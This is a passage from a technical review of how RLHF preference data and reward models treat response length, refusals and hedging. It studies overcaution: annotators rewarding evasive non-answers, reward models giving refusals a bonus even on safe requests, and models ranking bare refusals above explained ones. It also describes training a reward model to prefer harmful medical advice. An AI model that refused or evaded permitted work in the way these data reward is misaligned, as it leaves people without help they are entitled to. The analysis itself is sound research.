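This difference matters regardless of the effect of mixing the splits. If the audit's percentages hold for the whole harmless split, about 24,000 chosen responses there were either acceptable or unhelpful. *SEAL* found only 7,700 chosen refusals in the entire dataset. Even if all of them came from the harmless split, two thirds of those 24,000 responses, which avoided doing what was asked, would not have counted as refusals.

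A broader definition of refusal would include more of the audit's unhelpful responses. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) describe refusals as cases where a model declines or fails to fully carry out an instruction. They distinguish cases where the model *should not* comply, such as a request for help with a crime, from cases where it *cannot*, for instance because it lacks information. They note that earlier classifications mostly covered the first type. Many of the audit's unhelpful responses resemble the second.

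The two analyses also give different estimates of how many chosen responses were harmful. *SEAL* labeled 5.8% of all chosen responses as not harmless, or about 9,300. The audit's rate of 43.7% would mean about 18,600 harmful chosen responses in the harmless split alone. One likely reason is that *SEAL* asked whether the response was harmless "to the human", so advice that endangered somebody else could be labeled harmless. GPT-4 may also have been more lenient than the researchers.

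*SEAL* found so few refusals because it defined them narrowly. Oprea and Bâra's high count would make sense if they applied a broad indicator to whole transcripts. Mixing the splits could hide a real difference in either analysis, and neither reports the separate counts needed to check.

### Whether workers preferred evasion

The audit shows that many chosen responses were evasive, but not that they were more evasive than the rejected ones, so it doesn't establish that annotators preferred evasion. The early model may have often misunderstood people, in which case many of the chosen and rejected responses alike would be failed answers.

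The audit's figures are consistent with workers picking at random, always identifying the worse response, or anything in between. If workers picked at random, the rejected responses would contain the same mix as the chosen ones, and 56% of them would be acceptable or unhelpful. If workers always identified the worse response, they would choose a harmful one only when both were harmful, so both would have been harmful in 43.7% of pairs. Assuming the two responses in a pair were harmful independently of each other, any one response would have been harmful with probability √0.437, or 66%. The rejected responses would then have been harmful 88% of the time, leaving 12% that were acceptable or unhelpful.

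In *SEAL*, GPT-4 labelled 94.2% of chosen responses harmless, compared with 89.5% of rejected ones. If the helpful pairs contributed nothing to this difference, the gap within the harmless split would be about 18 points. Workers therefore probably did tend to pick out the more harmful response, as the instructions asked. About four in five of the chosen responses that weren't harmful were failures to answer, so avoiding harm usually meant accepting a response that didn't answer.

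Anthropic's first-hand account supports this reading. Bai and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional AI* that the company's earlier assistant became evasive because workers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They gave no count, but they knew the data and the people who produced it. They later told workers comparing new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The original instructions had given workers no such reason to prefer an explanation to a blank refusal.

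None of this shows that workers preferred a bare refusal to one with reasons. They may rarely have had that choice, because so few responses were acceptable. An explanation might even have been a slight disadvantage, if discussing the harmful subject made a response look worse than one that ignored it. To find out, researchers would need to sort both responses in a sample of harmless pairs into the five kinds and count which kind workers preferred when the two differed.

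The common description of chosen harmless responses as "shorter and more evasive" is therefore better supported on length, at least on average, than on evasiveness. "More evasive" is probably right if it includes failures to understand, but nobody has measured it directly. The published counts don't support the narrower claim that chosen responses contain more explicit refusals than rejected ones.

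## How well simple rules predict the labels

Always picking the longer response matches the label in 52% to 69% of preference pairs, depending on the dataset. Reward models in the same studies score about 60% to 80%. On HH-RLHF as a whole, the length rule barely beats guessing, partly because the effect of length reverses between the helpful and harmless splits. Nobody seems to have tested a refusal-phrase rule on the harmless split, but published counts suggest that a rule based only on explicit refusals could not match a reward model there.

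### Baselines that ignore content

A predictor that deliberately ignores what the task is supposed to measure is a more demanding baseline for a reward model than guessing. If that predictor does nearly as well as a reward model that scores 70%, the model's score is weak evidence that it has learned the task.

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. If the premise is "A dog is running on a beach", then "An animal is outdoors" is true and "The dog is asleep" is false. The question makes little sense without the premise, but in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model that saw only the hypothesis. On SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, it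 gave the right label 69.0% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%, and the best model at the time that saw both sentences scored 89.3%.

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets tested. Its largest relative gains came on SNLI and a similar dataset, for which workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. Some of the words they used helped predict the label. Researchers still use this baseline, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

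Poliak and colleagues also describe an earlier result closer to preference data. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Schwartz and colleagues achieved the best score at the time by ignoring the story and looking only at the writing style of the endings. Other studies found that sentence length, sentiment and negation were enough for high accuracy.

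A length rule is a cruder version of the same test, since it uses only one number from each response. But a good score is harder to interpret. In natural language inference, the label is supposed to depend on the premise, so if a model does well without it, the data is probably flawed. In preference data, longer responses may be better, so a length rule can beat 50% even if every label is right.

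In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on preference data that kept only the opening part of each response. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a model trained on the first half of each response scored 75.88%, and one trained on full responses scored 75.85%. With only the first quarter, the score fell to 69.92%. On another training set, keeping only the first half of each response raised the score from 65.96% to 72.16%.

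Good and bad responses may differ early on, but the shortcuts could also survive truncation. A stock refusal usually comes at the start, and if both responses lose the same proportion of their tokens, the longer one is still longer.

### The length rule

Singhal and colleagues measured the length rule on three datasets and trained a reward model on each. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The Stack Exchange dataset contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote one response to be better than the other.

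Hauptvogel and colleagues provide figures for HH-RLHF and three other datasets. Their length rule made no choice when two lengths were equal or fell outside set limits. On HH-RLHF it made a choice in 88.5% of pairs and was right in 52.4% of those. Treating the remaining pairs as coin flips gives

0.885 × 52.4% + 0.115 × 50% ≈ 52.1%.

The table applies the same adjustment to all four of their datasets.

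| Dataset | Source of the labels | Length rule | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | Instructions to the model writing the responses | 63.1% | 80% |
| HH-RLHF, both splits | People | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| MT-Bench | People | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| UltraFeedback, original scores | GPT-4 | 56.5% | 64.3% |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated scores | GPT-4 | 66.6% | 71.6% |

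The reward-model figures in the last four rows are F1 scores, which are close to accuracy when the two answers are equally common. The reward models were also trained on little data, about 14,500 pairs for HH-RLHF and fewer than 1,000 for MT-Bench. More data would probably widen the gap between them and the length rule.

In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the length rule's gain over guessing is 44% to 50% of the reward model's. On WebGPT, for instance, the rule's accuracy is 5.7 points above 50% and the reward model's is 11.5 points above. The two may be right about different pairs, so this doesn't mean that half of the reward model's gain comes from length.

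The gap is smaller for models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward for each response. Singhal and colleagues found that these implied rewards favored the chosen response in 57% of WebGPT pairs and 62% of Stack Exchange pairs, within three points of the length rule. The margin of error for the about 1,600 WebGPT test pairs is around 2.4 points, so the WebGPT difference could be due to chance. On RLCD, DPO scored 78%, far above the length rule. MT-Bench is another near match, with a gap of 2.2 points that is well within the margin of error for its 386 test pairs.

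Always picking the longer response is right in 52.4% of HH-RLHF pairs. This figure combines the helpful and harmless splits, so HH-RLHF may appear to be the dataset least affected by length because opposite preferences in the two splits partly cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that the shorter response is chosen in 56% of harmless pairs. The rule would then be right in 44% of those pairs, and would have to be right in about 55% of helpful pairs to reach 52.4% overall. Picking the longer response in helpful pairs and the shorter one in harmless pairs would be right in about 56% of all pairs.

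For helpful pairs alone, *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) lists six reward models with accuracies from 55.4% to 71.0%. A length rule with 55% accuracy would roughly match the weakest model and score 16 points below the strongest.

Combining several simple rules did not help much either. Hauptvogel and colleagues added rules for readability, vocabulary, sentiment, numbers, phrase patterns and three lists of objectionable words. Together, the rules predicted 53.0% of the HH-RLHF labels that had not been used to calibrate them. The most accurate rule, which picked the response with fewer offensive words, was right 60% of the time but applied to only 1.3% of pairs.

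One of the combined model's errors shows what these rules miss. A person asked what year Nebraska joined the union, and the two responses were "1867" and "What year?" The combined model preferred "What year?", the longer response.

### How accurate a refusal-phrase rule could be

A refusal-phrase rule can only choose when exactly one of the two responses contains a phrase on its list. Let c be the share of pairs where this happens, and q the share of those pairs in which the response with the phrase was chosen. The rule is right in cq of all pairs. In the remaining 1 − c, both responses contain a phrase or neither does, so the rule has to guess and is right half the time:

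accuracy = cq + (1 − c)/2.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of harmless pairs have the phrase in exactly one response, and that this response was chosen in 85% of them. The accuracy is

0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70/2 = 60.5%.

The rule could use length instead of guessing in the other 70% of pairs. If picking the shorter response is right 56% of the time there, the accuracy rises to

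0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.56 = 64.7%.

A reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Anthropic's harmless data reached 68% accuracy. If numbers like these held in the real data, two crude features could come within a few points of a trained model.

Published counts of refusals offer a way to check. In the formula, cq is the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the phrase, and c(1 − q) is the share in which only the rejected one does. Pairs where both have it raise the totals for chosen and rejected responses equally. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

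accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of chosen responses with the phrase − share of rejected responses with the phrase).

In the illustration, the two shares differ by 25.5 − 4.5 = 21 points, and half of that is the 10.5-point gain over guessing.

*SEAL* found refusals equally common among chosen and rejected responses, so a rule that detected exactly those refusals would score 50% on the full dataset. In the harmless split alone, *SEAL*'s counts imply a gap of at most 18 points between the two refusal rates, so the rule would score at most 59%. Under *SEAL*'s narrow definition of refusal, the rule can't match a reward model that scores 68%, and the illustration above overstates the rule's accuracy.

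A broader rule might do better if it also detected failures to understand. To match 68%, it would have to flag chosen responses 36 percentage points more often than rejected ones. In Chehbouni and colleagues' audit, 56.3% of chosen harmless responses either failed to answer or handled the request acceptably. A rule that detected all of these would reach 68% if such responses made up no more than about 20% of rejected ones, but nobody has published that share. The rule would also have to recognize nonsense and repeated questions, which a list of phrases can't do reliably.

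### Published phrase lists

Researchers have published many lists of refusal phrases, but generally use them to classify what a trained model writes, not to predict preference labels. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a study of false refusals, searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". Its researchers checked part of the results by hand and found that the search caught most refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, but differed slightly from human judgments on harmful requests. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses ten strings, including "I apologize", "I can't" and "advise against".

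These lists suit recent models, which refuse in fairly standard wording, better than the early models behind HH-RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a person asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response is "No. That would be illegal and unethical." and the rejected response provides an address. The refusal contains no phrase from either list, so a rule based on them would miss this clear refusal. A rule that picks the shorter response would label the pair correctly.

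The nearest published test is the phrase-pattern rule from Hauptvogel and colleagues. They had GPT-4 suggest patterns that might be typical of good or bad responses, such as lists of pros and cons or expressions of uncertainty, and kept those that were at least 10% more frequent in one group. On HH-RLHF, the rule made a choice in 27.9% of pairs and was right in 54.4% of those. With random guesses on the remaining pairs, its overall accuracy would be 51.2%. This may be slightly too high, because they selected the patterns and measured the accuracy on the same pairs.

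Their test combined both splits and was not limited to refusals, so it provides little evidence about harmless pairs. No published study has directly tested whether a refusal-phrase rule can match a reward model on harmless data. A researcher could easily do this by applying a published list of refusal phrases to the final responses in the roughly 2,300 harmless test pairs, then reporting c, q and a reward model's accuracy on the same pairs. With that many pairs, the margin of error would be about two points.

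The result might not carry over to newer datasets, because it depends on what annotators were told. Under the labeling guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle both images and text, a simple "I can't answer this question" scores 0 for harmlessness, and only detailed, well-reasoned responses score 2 or 3. A rule that favored stock refusals could do worse than chance on labels like these.

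### Adding length and refusal to a reward model

Another way to measure a feature's value is to give it to a reward model along with the text and see how much accuracy rises. Oprea and Bâra did this on HH-RLHF with four features.

| Input to the reward model | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal indicator | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity between prompt and response | 77% |
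| Text and toxicity score | 78% |
| Text and all four features | 83% |

These gains measure how much a feature improves predictions when added to the text, not how well it predicts the labels on its own. A model given the text can already estimate its length and detect a refusal, so the gains could have been zero even if the model relied heavily on both shortcuts. The 3-point gain from length suggests that the text-only model did not fully use length.

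Length adds 3 points, although the length rule alone is only about 2 points better than guessing. The model's design may explain this. Oprea and Bâra let each feature interact with the model's representation of the text, so length could raise a response's score after an ordinary question and lower it after a harmful one. The length rule can't make this adjustment because it ignores the prompt.

The features' separate gains of 2, 3, 5 and 6 points add up to 16, but their combined gain is 11. The features therefore seem to overlap more than they reinforce each other, despite Oprea and Bâra's emphasis on combining them. However, gains also become harder to achieve as accuracy rises.

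The 83% needs confirmation because Anthropic's reward model, with 52 billion parameters, scored about 72% on helpful pairs, and the model here has only about 435 million. All four features are calculated from text already in the model's input, though the toxicity and similarity scores come from other trained models and may add outside knowledge.

### What equal accuracy does not show

Even if a simple rule matched a reward model's accuracy, the two could be working in completely different ways. Suppose both score 70%. They might be wrong about the same 30% of pairs, in which case they agree on every pair. Or their errors might not overlap at all, in which case they disagree on 60% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58%:

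0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 helpful pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more in line with the person's beliefs. A simple statistical model using only these comparisons predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, almost the same as the 72% from Anthropic's reward model. The features therefore capture much of what predicts workers' choices, but the similar accuracy doesn't show that the reward model uses them. Likewise, a matching score from a list of phrases wouldn't show that the reward model uses phrases.

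Errors in the labels also push scores together. Suppose that 25% of labels are wrong at random. A perfect judge of quality would then score only 75%. A judge that is right about quality 90% of the time would score

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%,

and one that is right 70% of the time would score 60%. A 20-point difference in judgment would appear as a 10-point difference in accuracy. With Anthropic's researchers agreeing with its workers only about 63% of the time, some narrowing of this kind is likely in HH-RLHF.

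Systematic labeling errors can distort accuracy scores more than random ones. If hurried workers tend to choose the longer response when it is worse, the length rule scores higher because it predicts their mistakes, while a careful judge scores lower for disagreeing with them.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average still scored the rejected response higher. The researchers then sorted validation pairs by the models' average preference and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly favored the chosen response, but in only 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly favored the rejected one.

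Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that many of the disputed labels are wrong, and many probably are. But the reward models could also favor longer answers, as Saito and colleagues observed in GPT-4, so some of the disputed labels may be correct choices of a short response that the models scored lower for its length. Wang and colleagues also found that reversing the labels of the most disputed pairs improved performance on validation data. This doesn't prove the labels were wrong, since removing exceptions to a shortcut could also make the remaining labels easier to predict.

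### Comparing predictions pair by pair

To find out whether a reward model behaves like a simple rule, researchers need to compare the model's choice with the rule's on each pair. They should report how often the two agree and how accurate the model is on pairs where the rule is wrong. In the following invented example, two reward models have the same overall accuracy, and a length rule is right in 60% of pairs.

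| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the length rule is right | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy where the length rule is wrong | 40% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with the length rule | 78% | 54% |

Model A does worse than chance on comparisons where length predicts the wrong label, while Model B is equally accurate whether length predicts the right label or the wrong one. Overall accuracy alone would not show this difference.

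Singhal and colleagues published a similar comparison for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD. They trained each reward model for several passes through the data and recorded the difference between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. They then grouped the pairs by their average score difference and applied the length rule to each group. The higher the model scored the chosen response relative to the rejected one, the more often the chosen response was longer. When the model scored the rejected response much higher, that response was longer in the great majority of pairs. The length rule would therefore also make most of the reward models' most confident mistakes.

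But most pairs had an average score difference near zero, so this pattern describes the models' confident choices better than their typical ones. Singhal and colleagues did not report the same analysis for Anthropic's harmless data.

A model may also have low accuracy where the rule is wrong even if it doesn't use the rule. If longer responses are usually better, the pairs in which the shorter one was chosen will include more close calls and more labeling errors, and even a model that judged only content would do worse on them. Conflict pairs avoid this problem because they don't rely on the original labels.

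## What reward models learn from length and refusal

Reward models trained on helpfulness data tend to score longer answers to the same question higher, while those trained on harmlessness data tend to score them slightly lower. Training on HH-RLHF also raised one reward model's scores for refusals. Some newer models instead penalize length, and sometimes score a correct but wordy answer below a wrong one.

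### Correlation among answers to one prompt

Some questions call for longer answers than others, and a reward model may score the answers to those questions higher for reasons unrelated to length. Singhal and colleagues controlled for this by comparing answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a language model, scored each one, and calculated the Pearson correlation between length and score. They then averaged the correlations over many prompts.

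The correlation is 1 if scores rise in a straight line with length, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if scores fall in a straight line. Suppose four answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens score 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The correlation is 0.74, even though the longest answer doesn't have the highest score.

| Training data | Accuracy of picking the longer response | Correlation of length and reward |
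|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD, helpful prompts | 63.1% | 0.67 |
| Anthropic's harmless data | not reported | about −0.3 |

WebGPT has the weakest length pattern in its labels, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. This can happen because the correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, not how many points a longer answer gains. A model that learned only length from WebGPT would score the longer response just 0.23 points higher (log(0.557/0.443)), yet its scores could correlate almost perfectly with length. The correlation of 0.72 therefore suggests that the reward model learned little else that varied among the eight answers. The squared correlation is the share of variation in scores explained by a linear relationship with length, which is roughly half for WebGPT and 30% for Stack Exchange.

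For the harmless model, the share is only about 9%. Singhal and colleagues describe this as no length correlation, but the negative sign matches the data, in which chosen harmless responses are shorter on average.

A reward model trained on both HH-RLHF splits seems to favor longer responses overall. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and found a strong positive relationship. Their plot combines responses to different prompts, so it can't be compared directly with the correlations above.

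The positive correlation makes sense because nearly three quarters of HH-RLHF pairs are helpfulness comparisons. But a model trained on both splits could have learned either to reward length in general or to reward it after ordinary questions and penalize it after harmful ones. If most of the 4,000 responses answered ordinary questions, both rules would produce the same plot. Calculating the correlation separately for ordinary and harmful prompts would distinguish them.

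### Why length gets so much weight

When Singhal and colleagues' reward models were most confident, whether right or wrong, they mostly chose the longer response. For most other pairs, the two scores stayed nearly equal from one pass through the training data to the next.

The researchers concluded that the models could not learn clear features from most of the data, so a small number of easy pairs had a large influence. In many of these easy pairs, the preferred response was the longer one. When they removed the pairs in the middle of the RLCD range and trained on the rest, the same pattern appeared. When they removed the easiest pairs instead, the scores clustered more tightly around zero, as they had on WebGPT, where the length pattern was strongest.

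This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because gaps near zero could also come from mislabeled pairs or from pairs whose responses are equally good. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion, so model size does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how such features gain weight. It analyzes a simple model that scores a response as a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine quality and others, called spurious, do not. The analysis concerns DPO, but for this model the DPO loss has the same form as a reward model's loss.

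At the start of training, the reward model predicts a probability of 50% for every pair, so every pair has the same influence on the weights. The first update to each feature's weight is proportional to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length increases from the first step.

Moya and colleagues show that this weight generally remains after later updates, although those updates could in principle remove it. They attribute this to *mean bias*, where the spurious feature differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, and *correlation leakage*, where the feature varies with quality.

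The simplest case has one quality feature and one spurious feature, length. If both are scaled so that the squared differences between responses average 1, their equations give

weight on length = k × (L − ρQ) / (1 − ρ²).

Here L is how much longer chosen responses are on average, Q is how much better they are on average, and ρ measures how strongly differences in length and quality correlate. The constant k is positive and depends on the strength of the KL penalty.

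The term ρQ is the length difference we would expect simply because better responses tend to be longer. If Q is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3, the expected difference is 0.12. The weight on length then depends on how the actual difference compares:

- If chosen responses are longer by 0.20, length gets a positive weight of about 0.09k.
- If they are longer by exactly 0.12, length gets no weight.
- If they are no longer than rejected ones, length gets a negative weight of about −0.13k.

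The second case shows that a correlation between length and quality does not by itself make a reward model favor length. If workers judge only quality and the model can measure quality fully, the two causes cancel out and length gets no bonus. Length gets a bonus only if workers reward length itself or the model misses part of what makes responses better, as real reward models probably do. A model that couldn't detect quality at all would give length a weight of kL, with no correction for ρQ.

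The third case matters because developers sometimes balance their data so that chosen responses are, on average, no longer than rejected ones. The formula predicts that this can produce a penalty for length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets, the correlation became slightly negative on WebGPT and Stack Exchange (−0.13 and −0.09). On RLCD it stayed at 0.62, which this simple model does not explain.

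More data of the same kind doesn't help, because L, Q and ρ describe the data's overall pattern and don't change with the number of pairs. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small neural network. When they reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, the network's accuracy stayed near 25% even as they added training pairs.

They also trained a language model with DPO to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data irrelevant facts, such as the size of the lobby, also tended to favor the better one. The model was right 92% of the time on similar data. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant facts no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when they favored the worse hotel.

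The hotel experiment separates relevant from irrelevant facts by design, which is much harder to do with length in a real conversation. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own summary, lists the language model as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has only about one billion parameters. A larger model might separate the two kinds of facts better.

### Refusals before and after training on HH-RLHF

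*SEAL* examines what HH-RLHF teaches a reward model about refusals by comparing two public models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three datasets of answers and summaries, and the later one on the same three plus HH-RLHF.

Using GPT-4's labels for each response, the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates how much each label adds to the score when the others stay the same:

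score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (coefficient × label) + error.

The baseline means that the regression compares responses to the same prompt.

| Label | Coefficient before HH-RLHF | Coefficient after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Coherent | +0.23 | −0.38 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.61-point lead means a refusal has a 65% chance of beating a non-refusal with the same other labels. Before training on HH-RLHF, the chance was 47%. In practice, a refusal usually differs in other ways too. The next table sums the coefficients for a harmless, unhelpful refusal against three alternatives, assuming all other labels match.

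| Alternative to the refusal | Refusal wins before HH-RLHF | Refusal wins after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer that helps the person | 15% | 83% |
| Harmless reply that doesn't help, such as a misunderstanding | 47% | 65% |
| Harmless answer that helps the person | 29% | 38% |

Most of the change in the first row comes from the harmlessness coefficient, as developers would want. The bonus for refusal itself is smaller, but it also applies when the request is safe. A helpful answer to a safe request still usually scores higher than a refusal, though by less than before.

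Refusals gained a bonus even though they are equally common among chosen and rejected responses. This is probably because most refusals are unhelpful, and they did better than other unhelpful responses, which were rejected more often than chosen.

Coherence had a negative coefficient, meaning that after training on HH-RLHF, the model scored incoherent responses slightly higher, other things being equal. This may be because of the many failed answers labeled "chosen" in the harmless split. However, coherence overlaps with helpfulness, so the regression may not have fully separated the two.

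The model's choices matched the workers' in 57% of HH-RLHF pairs before it was trained on them and in 74% afterward. After training, they differed in the other 26%. In 18% of all pairs they had also differed before training, and in 8% they had matched.

Labeling errors probably explain some of these disagreements. When GPT-4's labels favored one response, they matched the workers' choice in 86% of the pairs the model got right both times, but in only 34% of the pairs it got wrong both times.

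Of all the labels, a refusal among the rejected responses was most strongly associated with disagreement between the model and the workers, and a refusal among the chosen responses was most strongly associated with agreement. A general bonus for refusals would produce this pattern.

The regression's labels did not include length, so the refusal coefficient may partly reflect brevity. The regression also gives a single coefficient for refusals, whether the request is harmful or ordinary, so a large bonus for refusing harmful requests could hide a penalty for refusing ordinary ones.

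### Which refusals reward models prefer

SEAL's refusal label doesn't distinguish a bare refusal from one with an explanation. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information without actionable details, and without saying that anything has been left out.

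First, 480 people rated responses to requests that looked neutral. Each participant was told to imagine either a harmless or a malicious motive for the request. Full compliance received the best ratings with either motive. Partial compliance came next, reducing positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Direct refusal did worst, and explanations did slightly better than redirection.

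The researchers then had five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, score the same five kinds of response to 45 neutral-looking requests and 440 that looked harmful. Among the alternatives to full compliance, partial compliance often scored lowest, although users liked it best. Several models scored direct refusal highest when the motive was malicious.

The models had no blanket preference for refusals. For neutral-looking requests, most ranked full and partial compliance highest when the motive was harmless, and direct and explained refusals highest when it was malicious. The models also disagreed with each other, and two of them ranked full compliance first on the harmful-looking requests whatever the motive.

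Users' ratings aren't a good standard for how harmful requests should be handled, since users also preferred full compliance with malicious ones. Scoring partial compliance below a refusal may be justified if even general information could help someone cause harm. A reward model might also score partial compliance lower because the response is deliberately vague.

The comparison between direct and explained refusals is more informative, because neither provides what the person asked for. A reward model that scores the direct refusal higher is rewarding the response that users find less helpful, with no obvious gain in safety. But explained refusals are usually longer, so the higher score could reflect brevity rather than refusal style.

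### Three ways to test whether a model relies on a feature

Three kinds of test can show whether a reward model responds to length or refusal itself, or to something correlated with it.

One way to test whether a reward model relies on length is to compare responses of similar length. If the model is accurate on ordinary pairs but close to chance on length-matched pairs, it probably relied on length. Singhal and colleagues used a version of this method by grouping responses into 20-token bands and comparing scores within each band. Good accuracy on matched pairs doesn't show that a model ignores length, because it may still score the longer response too highly when lengths differ.

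Another approach is to edit a response so that only the feature changes, then see how much the score changes. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, turn this into a single measure. They take pairs that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features, square the difference between the two scores, and average the results. A model that ignores the spurious features gets zero. Without squaring, a preference for long responses in some pairs could cancel out a preference for short ones in others.

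It is hard to edit one feature of a response without changing others. *SEAL* used Mistral 7B, a small language model, to reword a random 1% of HH-RLHF pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with workers fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features the researchers checked, only the positivity of the text had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 10% to 13% when the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one became more positive.

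The third kind of test uses conflict pairs, where the feature and quality favor different responses. RewardBench has two sets of pairs that together test refusals this way. In the "should refuse" set, the prompts are harmful, so refusing is correct. In the "should respond" set, the prompts only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, so refusing is wrong.

A model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, and one that always preferred compliance would score the reverse. If the sets were the same size, both models would average 50%. Reporting the two scores separately shows which type of response a model favors, which the average alone would not.

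### Length and hedging in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. One was the OpenAssistant model from *SEAL* that was trained on HH-RLHF. The other four were newer and performed much better on standard benchmarks.

For each problem, the researchers prepared a correct solution, an incorrect one, and a longer version of the correct one. The correct and incorrect solutions averaged 171 and 184 words, and the longer version averaged 477. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the short and long correct solutions above the incorrect one. A model that scored solutions only on correctness would do equally well with both.

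All five models showed a statistically significant difference, but not in the same direction. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length. It usually favored the correct solution when it was much longer, so the model was responding to length rather than the mathematics.

Several of the newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, sometimes scoring it below an incorrect one. A reader might reasonably prefer 171 words to 477 for a simple math problem, but that would only justify scoring the long solution somewhat below a short correct one, not below an incorrect one.

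Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove the preference for length went too far, because the developers had curated the training data for this purpose. The formula from Moya and colleagues suggests how this could happen. The model can learn to penalize length if better responses tend to be longer but chosen and rejected responses have the same average length.

A reward model's scores can correlate positively with response length even when the model is biased against length. On RewardBench 2, an updated version of the benchmark, the correlation was 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model. It was still positive, at 0.27, for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that penalized wordy solutions in the math test. Longer responses in the benchmark may have been better on average, or may have answered prompts whose responses scored higher.

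The correlations were much weaker among responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts and found an average correlation of 0.10 across the five models, ignoring the sign. On math problems the average was 0.08. Both averages are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on helpfulness data in 2023, although the prompts and the models writing the responses also differed.

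Hedging is another surface feature that can affect scores. Fein and colleagues compared direct answers, such as "The answer is 12", with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models preferred the direct version even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

This is close to a pure edit test, because the answer stays the same. It also shows that cautious wording does not always raise a response's score. A refusal may score well after a malicious request, but expressing doubt after a factual question scores badly, even when the doubt is appropriate.

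### Controlling an experiment for length and hedging

These biases can also distort experiments on other questions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* tested whether a reward model trained to prefer harmful advice about one topic would also prefer harmful advice about others. If the harmful responses had been consistently longer or more confident, the model could have learned to prefer that style, and the result would have looked like a general preference for harm.

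The researchers matched the harmful and sound responses for length and hedging, and generated them in separate passes so that the model writing them would not give them contrasting styles. They used one language model to write the training pairs and another to write the test pairs, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognizing one model's writing patterns.

Finally, they trained a control model on pairs in which both responses gave sound medical advice and the more polite one was labeled "chosen". Any effect that also appeared in this model could not have come from learning to prefer harmful content.

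Before training, one of the reward models did not prefer the harmful response in any of the 799 test pairs. After training on 1,000 pairs of harmful medical advice, it preferred the harmful response in 87.6% of the test pairs, compared with 9.5% for the politeness control. Lengths in the medical training data were matched only approximately, but a gap of about 6% is unlikely to explain such a large change.

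The 9.5% for the control shows why matching surface features isn't enough. Training on politeness alone shrank the average lead of sound responses from 37 points to 3, so some harmful responses scored higher than sound ones. Without the control, the researchers could have mistaken this effect of narrow training for a learned preference for harm.

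## How a preference for length becomes verbosity

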